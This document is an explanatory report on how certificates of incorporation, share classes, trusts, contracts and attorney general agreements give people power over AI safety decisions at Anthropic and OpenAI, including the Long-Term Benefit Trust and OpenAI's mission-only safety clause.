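# Safety powers in the charters and regulator agreements of AI companies

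## Which legal documents can give someone power over safety at an AI company?

Companies that build advanced AI make most of their safety promises in policies they can rewrite at any time. A few have also put safety into documents with legal force: the charter that creates the corporation, the rights attached to its shares, a trust, private contracts, and agreements with state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states. These documents can set who chooses the company's directors, what the directors must consider, and who may halt the release of an AI model.

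Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a duty to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect most of Anthropic's directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, filed on 26 October). Since October 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (legally OpenAI, Inc.), and a PBC that runs the business. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as a benefit corporation but later gave up that status and became an ordinary for-profit company.

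### The certificate, the bylaws and the board

Anthropic and OpenAI's PBC are both Delaware corporations, so most of the rules come from Delaware law. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* requires the certificate to give the company's name, its purpose and its classes of stock. The founders may add almost any lawful provision about how the company is run, including limits on the powers of its directors and stockholders. Later changes normally need the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The state keeps the certificate as a permanent public record, and it binds the company, its directors and everyone who buys its stock. Lawyers often call this document the "charter", but the OpenAI Charter is a separate document, a statement of principles from 2018.

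Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings, officers and committees. The stockholders can write and change them, and the certificate may give the directors the same power. A company does not file its bylaws with the state, so outsiders see them only if the company publishes them or securities law requires it to. Bylaws bind the same people as the certificate but rank below it, and a bylaw that conflicts with the certificate has no effect. If the directors can amend the bylaws on their own, they can remove a safety rule that restrains them.

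Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, gives the board of directors the power to manage the company, or to direct those who manage it, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The board picks the chief executive, who hires and runs the staff. Stockholders cannot cancel a product launch they dislike, but they can vote for different directors and, in some circumstances, sue.

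Under the exception in section 141(a), a company's certificate can take a power away from the board and give it to someone else. In principle, a company could use this to let a panel of scientists decide which models it may release, though few investors would like the idea.

Under section 141(c), a board can also delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of its own members, though the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. The committee's authority comes from the board that created it, so a committee of a parent company's board has no automatic authority within a subsidiary, which has its own board. Another document has to give the committee that authority.

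### What a public benefit corporation adds

An ordinary company can state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity", but a public benefit corporation (PBC) has to be more specific. Section 362, in Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to name at least one public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The sentence that names the benefit is the purpose clause.

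Section 365 then requires the directors to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit in the purpose clause. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argued that when Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, the price was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest as well.

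The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Suppose a board has a profitable model that might also help criminals. The directors can release it, citing the revenue and the benefit to honest users, or hold it back, citing the danger. Either decision can satisfy section 365. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023 when it explained why it also wanted a trust. It said that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

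The statute gives outsiders very little power. At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on its goals for the public benefit, how it measures them and its progress. It need not share the report with anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it. A director owes no duty to a member of the public merely because the public benefit concerns that person, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests.

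How this works at a very large listed company is mostly unknown. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With so much of other people's money invested, the company would find it hard to defend a decision to forgo profit for the public's benefit.

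### How far judges defer to directors

The business judgment rule would help directors who had to defend such a decision in court. Under this rule, Delaware judges presume that directors who make a business decision have informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was good for the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a text for law students, traces the rule to section 141(a). That section gives management to the board, so a judge should be slow to manage in its place. A stockholder who wants the court to examine the decision more closely must first overcome the presumption, for instance by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board decided without the relevant facts.

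The legislature wrote a similar protection for PBCs into section 365. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet because it requires only that some sensible person could have agreed. A decision meets it even if a challenger proves that most sensible people would have decided differently.

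Directors rarely risk their own money. Delaware law allows a company's certificate of incorporation to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, failing to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise.

Courts defer to directors on choices that the law leaves to them. If the certificate flatly forbids something, the directors have no discretion over it, and the judge decides what the provision means and whether the forbidden act occurred. Section 111 of Delaware's corporation law allows the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for company disputes, to hear cases about the meaning and enforcement of certificates and bylaws. A drafter who wants a safety rule to hold against a board determined to get around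 it will therefore try to leave the board as little discretion as possible.

### Choosing the directors: share classes and trusts

The board manages the company, so the power to choose its members is valuable. Section 141(d) allows a certificate to give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and to give some directors more votes than others. Under section 141(k), only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. These shares need not carry any claim on profits. Anthropic's Class T stock, which the Trust holds, has no economic rights, according to the Anthropic registration statement of 26 October 2026.

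The company writes these rights to elect directors into its certificate, so they are public, and other stockholders buy their shares subject to them. The holder can choose who sits on the board but can't make the board's decisions. A holder who wants to stop a particular model must persuade the directors, or replace them and hope that the new ones act in time.

A trust can hold shares of this kind. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for the good of others, the beneficiaries. Delaware also recognises the purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Whoever sets up the trust writes its terms, which bind the trustees and can stay private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, noted in October that Anthropic's trust agreement was not public and that the Trust did not have to make public filings about it.

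A trust without beneficiaries lacks the people who would normally take a bad trustee to court. Delaware law instead provides for an "enforcer", who can sue to hold the trustees to the trust's terms. The current rules are in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025. The trust's terms can appoint the enforcer, and if nobody is able and willing to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. A person whose only interest in the trust's purpose is that of the general public has no statutory right to ask for an appointment. The terms can also reserve enforcement to one person.

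Anthropic can enforce the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who drafted the arrangement for the company.

### Contracts between affiliates

Contracts can include details that a certificate leaves out. For example, Anthropic's trustees need to know what the company is doing before they can judge its directors. Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets the trustees ask the company for information and resources. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

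Some contracts run between affiliates, which are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiary. The two companies write the contract themselves, needn't show it to anyone else, and are usually the only ones bound by it. OpenAI has used one to give its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, power over the PBC, which builds and sells the models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit and the PBC were to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and to give the attorney general a copy promptly. In September 2026 the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) was still urging OpenAI to disclose the wording to the public.

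The same people may run both sides of a contract between affiliates, in which case neither side is likely to sue to enforce it. Section 141(a) creates a second weakness. If only the statute or the certificate can displace the board, a contract that restricts the board too much may be invalid. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to a company whose investors had secured extensive governance rights by contract just before it went public. In 2024, Delaware's legislature amended the corporation law to give companies more room for such contracts with their stockholders, so the limit is now looser than the case suggests. Putting the provision in the certificate avoids most of this objection.

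### Charities and attorneys general

A charity has no stockholders to vote out its directors. Its beneficiaries may be the people of a town or, for OpenAI's nonprofit, everyone alive, and a member of such a large group usually cannot sue over how the charity is run. State law gives that job to the attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

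A California statute gives the state's attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states supervise it.

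An attorney general has these powers whether or not the charity agrees to anything. An agreement adds specific promises, which the charity makes because it wants something in return. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business in 2025 without a fight in court, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware both attached conditions. California's conditions are in a public memorandum between its attorney general and the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025. The PBC is not a party in its own name, although many of the promises concern what it will do. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the memorandum alone. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, which lists the commitments she had obtained from OpenAI.

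Anthropic has no charity above it. Its Trust is formed under a Delaware statute on trusts for noncharitable purposes, so an attorney general's authority over charities does not give the state the same power there.

### One safety rule, written four ways

Each of these documents can hold firm wording or loose wording. Take an invented company whose founders fear that its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and suppose that they decide to put a rule about this in the certificate. They might begin with a statement of purpose:

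*The purpose of the company is to develop AI that does not add to the danger of biological weapons.*

The purpose clause in a company's charter states what the company is for. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), that purpose is also one of the interests directors must balance. The clause does not mention releasing models, so a board that released a worrying model could argue that it had weighed the danger against the model's use in finding vaccines. A judge would then apply the forgiving test in section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law.

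The founders could instead write a rule about what the directors may consider:

*When deciding whether to release a model, the directors shall consider only the danger of biological weapons and shall not consider revenue.*

Under this rule, the directors have a duty they can breach. Minutes showing that they approved a release to meet a sales target would be strong evidence of a breach. But the rule restricts only their reasons for a decision. Directors who considered only the danger and honestly thought it small could still approve the release, even if most experts disagreed with them.

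Or the founders could create a discretionary power, which lets someone act without fixing when they must:

*The safety committee may halt the release of any model that it believes would add to the danger of biological weapons.*

If the committee uses the power, the release must stop, and the chief executive cannot overrule the decision. This is much stronger than either of the earlier versions. But the word "may" lets the committee choose whether to act, so it does not break the rule by doing nothing. The value of the power depends on who the members are, what the company tells them and whether they are willing to make themselves unpopular.

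The last version is a trigger, a stated condition that obliges someone to do or stop something without making a fresh choice:

*If the laboratory named in Schedule A reports that a model has scored above 50 on its biological-weapons test, the company shall not release the model until the laboratory reports a score of 50 or below.*

Under a rule based on a test score, a judge would need to know the score and whether the company released the model, but not how dangerous the directors thought it was. This makes the rule certain, but the company must obey it even if the test is poor or goes out of date within months. Founders who worry about this have a reason to prefer a committee with good judgment.

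Delaware law permits triggers of this kind. Section 102(d) lets most provisions of a certificate depend on facts outside it, as long as the certificate sets out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts operate. The facts can include a decision by any person or body, including the company itself. The founders could therefore replace the laboratory's report with the condition "if the board determines that a model is too dangerous". The provision would still contain "shall not", but the board could avoid the obligation by never making the determination.

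## What does Anthropic's certificate of incorporation say about safety?

Three parts of Anthropic's certificate bear on safety: the purpose clause, the Class T stock that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors, and some clauses that require the company to warn the Trust before taking certain actions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, goes through the document article by article. The blogger, who had ordered the certificate from the state of Delaware, saw only standard corporate material apart from these provisions and the rules for amending them, but wanted a corporate law expert to check.

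### Which certificate is in force

Anthropic has rewritten its certificate several times. It amended the text in September 2026 to prepare for its stock market listing. That version did not yet give the founders special voting rights, so loops expected another amendment just before the offering closed.

Anthropic's filings match that forecast. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic said it would issue the founders' Class F share and authorise the employees' Class E stock immediately before the offering was complete. In the first version, filed a week earlier, it had planned to authorise Class E only on completion. Anthropic also refiled its amended and restated certificate, but the governance structure otherwise stayed the same, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

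The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026) in *Anthropic prices initial public offering*. The offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced. The certificate in force should therefore be the one the company described in its October and November filings. The most detailed public analyses cover versions from 2024 and September 2026, and the November rewrite may have changed clauses that they describe.

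### The purpose clause

The purpose clause is one sentence long. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the versions Delaware had on file up to 2024. The first, from 2021, committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" as its public benefit. Every later version kept the opening words but changed the aim to "the long term benefit of humanity". The September 2026 certificate, as quoted by loops, uses the later wording, and the listing prospectus repeats it in substance.

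The change helps a cautious director a little. Under the 2021 wording, a colleague who wanted to release a powerful model quickly could have pointed to "technological improvement". Under the present wording, the cautious director can answer that an accident might matter far more to humanity in the long term than a delay of a few months. The colleague can still argue that new medicines are a long-term benefit too.

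The words "responsibly develop and maintain" require care but don't specify how much. A board that sold a powerful model with no testing would struggle to call that responsible. But nearly every decision Anthropic will face lies between that and the most careful conduct imaginable, and the clause sets no standard for choosing within that range. It names no dangers, requires no tests, and doesn't use the word "safety". It doesn't use the word "release" either, though a court would probably treat putting a model on the market as part of developing and maintaining it.

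The clause also treats building advanced AI as the benefit. A company that paused for a year to fix a problem would still be developing AI responsibly. But if Anthropic gave up advanced AI for good because it concluded that nobody could build it safely, it would no longer be promoting the benefit in its certificate. Its directors would then have to rely on their duty under section 365 to the people the company affects.

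Anthropic presents the clause mainly as a permission. Its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says that being a public benefit corporation gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh how a decision affects outsiders, for example when deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. This latitude protects a board that wants to hold a model back, but it doesn't require the board to do so.

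The purpose is broad, as the company's own measure of success shows. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) judges its progress against five "pillars". Two concern safety: solving the technical problems of AI safety, and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cites as evidence of progress new protein designs, help for teams fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. All of this can count as benefiting humanity in the long term, so a director can cite the purpose clause as easily to support releasing a model as to oppose it.

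### From the Trust to a decision about a model

Anthropic created the Trust because it wanted more than latitude. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents of a 2021 funding round. In 2023 the company amended its certificate to create the Class T stock.

The Trust's power grew in stages. Morley and colleagues described a plan in which the trustees would elect one director out of five, then two, then three. According to the rule quoted in a reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or, if sooner, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the AI Lab Watch blogger put its start at November 2024. The trustees were due to elect their first director in September 2023 but did so late, and the election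 of Jay Kreps, a software executive, became public only in May 2024.

If the trustees believe a finished model is too dangerous to release, they have to work through the directors they have elected, because Class T stock carries no vote on the company's products. If those directors agree and have the votes, the board can order the chief executive to hold the model back and replace a chief executive who refuses. If the directors disagree, the trustees can elect others, but the model may already be on sale by the time the new directors have met, informed themselves and voted.

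The trustees cannot give the new directors orders either, because the balancing duty in section 365 binds every director, whoever elected them. The trustees have much the same duty. Anthropic says that the Trust's purpose is the same as the company's, and that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against the other interests covered by the duty. A trustee who considered only safety and ignored the stockholders would be departing from those terms.

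Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees choose the next ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. In late October 2026 the Trust had four members and one vacancy, according to Kahn (2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October. The vacancy dates from August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

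That last move is in slight tension with the Trust's role. In its announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and stressed that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. A trustee who might later take a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no sign that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

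### Who sits on the board

loops set out the board as it stood on 7 October 2026, under the September certificate. It had seven seats. The common stockholders had elected two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had the right to four seats and had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. (Anthropic had not announced who chose Liddell; loops worked it out by elimination.) The fourth seat had been empty since Kreps resigned in May.

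With six directors in office, a vote that split the Trust's three directors from the other three would have tied. Under the September certificate, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split this way over delaying a profitable model, Dario Amodei's second vote would therefore have defeated the Trust's directors. With a fourth Trust director, they could have won four to three.

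The September text no longer contained a rule from earlier versions that certain decisions, listed in a non-public agreement, needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. The Trust's directors could not have reached that threshold alone with either three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). loops suspects that the investors' director still had some special powers under a separate agreement.

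The listing changed how directors not chosen by the Trust join the board. They now face a general vote of stockholders, in which the founders hold 50.1%, according to the Anthropic filing of 2 November. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of 27 October 2026, mentions Hastings (the lead independent director), Narasimhan and Liddell, but no fourth Trust appointee. If the fourth Trust seat is still empty, the Trust controls most of the board's seats but has elected only half of the current directors.

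### The founders' share and the other classes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table is based on the 2 November filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
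| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

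Class F gives the seven co-founders control of the general vote through Founder LLC, which they own. New stock cannot dilute Founder LLC's share of the vote, and the founders can give away nearly all their ordinary shares without weakening it. This matters because each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Founder LLC loses its share of the vote if it has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

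The founders influence releases through their board seats and their jobs running the company. Class F secures the seats but gives the founders no direct say over releases. It shields them both from investors who want more profit and less caution and from investors who want the reverse. Anthropic's filing, which KSL quotes, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and buyers of the shares have to take that largely on trust.

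Class E stock may matter more than its limited vote suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, an employee who goes to work for a rival loses the stock. Its voters will therefore mostly be people whose careers still depend on Anthropic, or who have at least not left for a competitor.

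Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL explains that once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Under such a system, stockholders can usually replace only about a third of the directors in a year, which slows down anyone trying to take over the company. Class T stock does not expire. If it passed to a holder with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

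The Trust's control of the board also benefits management, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee.

### What Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance

The certificate gives the Trust one right unrelated to elections, which is the right to be notified before Anthropic takes certain actions. In 2023, Anthropic described these as actions that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business".

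One of them is a change of control. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets the 2024 text as requiring the company to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before the company sells or transfers stock carrying 50% or more of the total voting power. The clause makes sense as a defence, since a buyer with that many votes could begin to dismantle the Trust. Five calendar days is not long, though, and notice on a Friday evening would leave the trustees three working days to meet, take advice and persuade or replace directors. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2% of the votes, but admits to having no idea what that would cost the company.

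The September 2026 certificate also requires notice before Anthropic transfers what loops paraphrases as "a sufficiently capable model". Of the provisions that loops and the AI Lab Watch blogger describe, this one comes closest to making a duty depend on what an AI system can do. The scope of the duty depends on the clause's wording and the definition of such a model, but loops gives neither. A drafter could define capability by a test score, by the computing power used in training, or by the board's own judgement, which would be the easiest definition to avoid.

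The duty also applies to a transfer, which ordinarily means handing the model over to someone else. Anthropic would do that if it sold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or moved them to another company. Customers who use Claude over the internet receive its answers, not its weights. On that reading, Anthropic could train the most capable model in the world and offer it to the public without having to notify the Trust under this clause. The clause seems better suited to the risk that the company might move its most important asset to a business whose board the Trust does not elect.

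Notice does not give the Trust a veto. loops supposes that its purpose is to let the Trust act through its directors. However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, reported that the Trust can block important decisions. It may have meant that the Trust can do so by controlling the board, since a majority of directors can block almost anything. Anthropic's 2023 account and the summary in its prospectus mention no separate veto. When the article appeared, on 22 October 2026, the Trust's terms were still secret. Four days later, Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with the registration statement, as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 in Rijo's list, so investors can now read terms that loops had been asking the company to publish.

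### The safety and risk committee and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in late October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL, and both were from the Trust's side of the board. Like any board committee, it has only the authority that the board gives it, which could range from the final say on every release to only a right to give advice. The committee is probably useful to the Trust mainly as a source of information, because two directors whose job is to follow safety closely are better placed to notice a problem than a full board that meets a few times a year to discuss everything.

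Anthropic keeps its more specific safety conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote and can revise. The policy calls for extra precautions in certain circumstances, including "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo reported that the company warned investors on 2 November that it might imminently meet that definition. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

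Anthropic has said publicly that a condition in its policy, which depends on what AI can do, has been met. But meeting it did not change anyone's rights under the certificate. The trustees may well have had views on this. Kahn reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. The leaders can decline the advice, and the company could remove any formal role that the policy gave the Trust. The Trust's right to elect directors is much harder to remove, because overriding the Trust takes a large supermajority of stockholders.

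### How much power over safety does this amount to?

Anthropic's case for the structure starts with people who have no contract with the company, such as a bystander whom a criminal might harm with the help of AI. Unlike customers, who can bargain over price and quality, these people can't negotiate with the company. In an ordinary company the directors answer to stockholders, who feel only a small part of such harms, and Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to put stockholders' money first. The Trust is meant to counter that pressure as a stockholder that has no money at stake and can dismiss a majority of the board. Anthropic expected the trustees to think about rare and extreme events, not to interfere in everyday business. They were to ensure that managers had good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks and secure them properly, even if that meant not being first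 to market.

Anthropic also wanted to be able to correct its mistakes. It called the Trust an experiment and, in 2023, was not ready to recommend the design to anyone else. KSL quotes a similar aim from the 2026 filing, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This aim is reasonable. If Anthropic had written a list of dangerous capabilities into its certificate in 2021, the list would probably look odd by now, and a board that can stop anything can also stop things that nobody thought to list.

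Mowshowitz is not persuaded. He expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as Class F lasts, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone. Even then, he thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano has since left, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 came from AI safety research. A former central banker may be good at judging whether a board is doing its job but still need the company's own staff to explain whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

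The Trust could answer that objection with its next appointment, but the design of its powers would be harder to fix. The notice clauses that loops and the AI Lab Watch blogger describe do not require Anthropic to tell the trustees that it is about to release a dangerous model, and no clause they describe obliges the trustees to act if they find out. The trustees have discretion over who sits on the board, and they can use it for safety if they choose. Four determined directors could stop any release at Anthropic for any reason that section 365 allows, and few outsiders have as much influence over a company of this size as the trustees do. But the trustees would first have to fill the empty seat, learn of the danger in time and find directors willing to say no to the people who run the company.

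They would also have to keep the decision from being reversed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that in November 2023 OpenAI's board used its undoubted legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. OpenAI's staff managed this by making it too difficult for the board to carry on. Anthropic's staff could try the same, and if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, they and the founders could also outvote the Trust.

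## What did OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization write into its certificate and its agreements with the attorneys general?

OpenAI's certificate limits what its directors may consider in decisions about safety, whereas Anthropic's leaves safety to the board's judgement. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can also halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to the limit and the committee's power in October 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its planned reorganisation.

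### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit managed that company, and a cap limited how much investors could earn from it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would lose control but keep a large shareholding and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) links the plan partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

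Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and later hired an investment bank to help analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control after all (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's board had decided this after talks with both attorneys general's offices.

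OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that it had completed the recapitalization, which replaced the old capped interests with ordinary shares in the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

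The nonprofit has only a 26% stake in OpenAI but controls it through Class N stock, which carries most of the votes in director elections as long as the nonprofit keeps even one share. Under paragraph 2 of the California memorandum, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the PBC's directors.

The nonprofit can also remove directors, and holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the nonprofit can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter think the other stockholders' power is weak because the nonprofit can immediately choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), is more worried that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Investors cannot pick the replacement, but a director who wants to keep the job has some reason not to anger them.

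### One mission for two companies

Paragraph 3 of the memorandum requires the PBC to have the same mission as the nonprofit. Article III of the PBC's certificate, filed on 28 October 2025, therefore commits the company to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the next sentence of Article III, the company "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely.

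The wording comes from the nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which the host Rob Wiblin read out in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The PBC did not adopt that certificate's ban on operating for anyone's private gain, a promise that a company with investors could not make.

The word "safely" appears only in the sentence that begins with "may". The main commitment still implies some concern for safety, since an AI system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. But, as at Anthropic, a director can also cite that commitment to support releasing a useful model.

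OpenAI also describes its mission in its annual tax return. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had changed that description six times in nine filings. The latest version dropped every reference to safety. The change reflects how OpenAI presents itself, but a tax return cannot amend a certificate, and the nonprofit's certificate has contained the present wording since at least 2020.

OpenAI's mission describes a result, whereas Anthropic's purpose clause treats developing advanced AI as the public benefit itself. Nothing in OpenAI's mission requires OpenAI to be the one that builds AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent in April 2025, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The difference in wording could matter if a company wanted to stop developing AI. OpenAI's directors could give up building AGI and still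 claim to be pursuing the mission, but they could also decide that humanity would be safest if OpenAI built it first.

### The mission-only clause

Under Delaware's default rule, the PBC's directors could have weighed stockholders' financial interests against safety. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI changed that default in the certificate. OpenAI changed it in Article III, and paragraph 8 of the California memorandum describes the provision.

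Under the certificate, the PBC's board "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule applies to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", so it isn't limited to model releases. The newsletter that obtained the certificate published it on the day of the announcement, alongside Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI had not amended the certificate by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

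The clause opens by stating that the company has "considered the appropriate balance" of the interests that a PBC must weigh. This seems designed to answer the objection that a certificate cannot tell directors to ignore two of the three interests in section 365. OpenAI can reply that it has already balanced those interests and given the mission priority on safety. The memorandum also calls the provision "consistent with Section 141(a)", which allows a certificate to change how a board manages the company.

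By following the rule, directors also satisfy their fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that they owe to the company and its stockholders. Neither they nor the company's officers can be liable for "complying or facilitating compliance" with it. For example, if the board followed the rule and withheld a model that would have earned billions, investors could not hold the directors liable for the lost profit.

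The clause limits what directors may consider but, like any such rule, leaves the decision to them. They must disregard what a model would earn for stockholders. But if the model could help people both find medicines and make a dangerous virus, the directors may weigh the lives saved against the lives lost and still release it.

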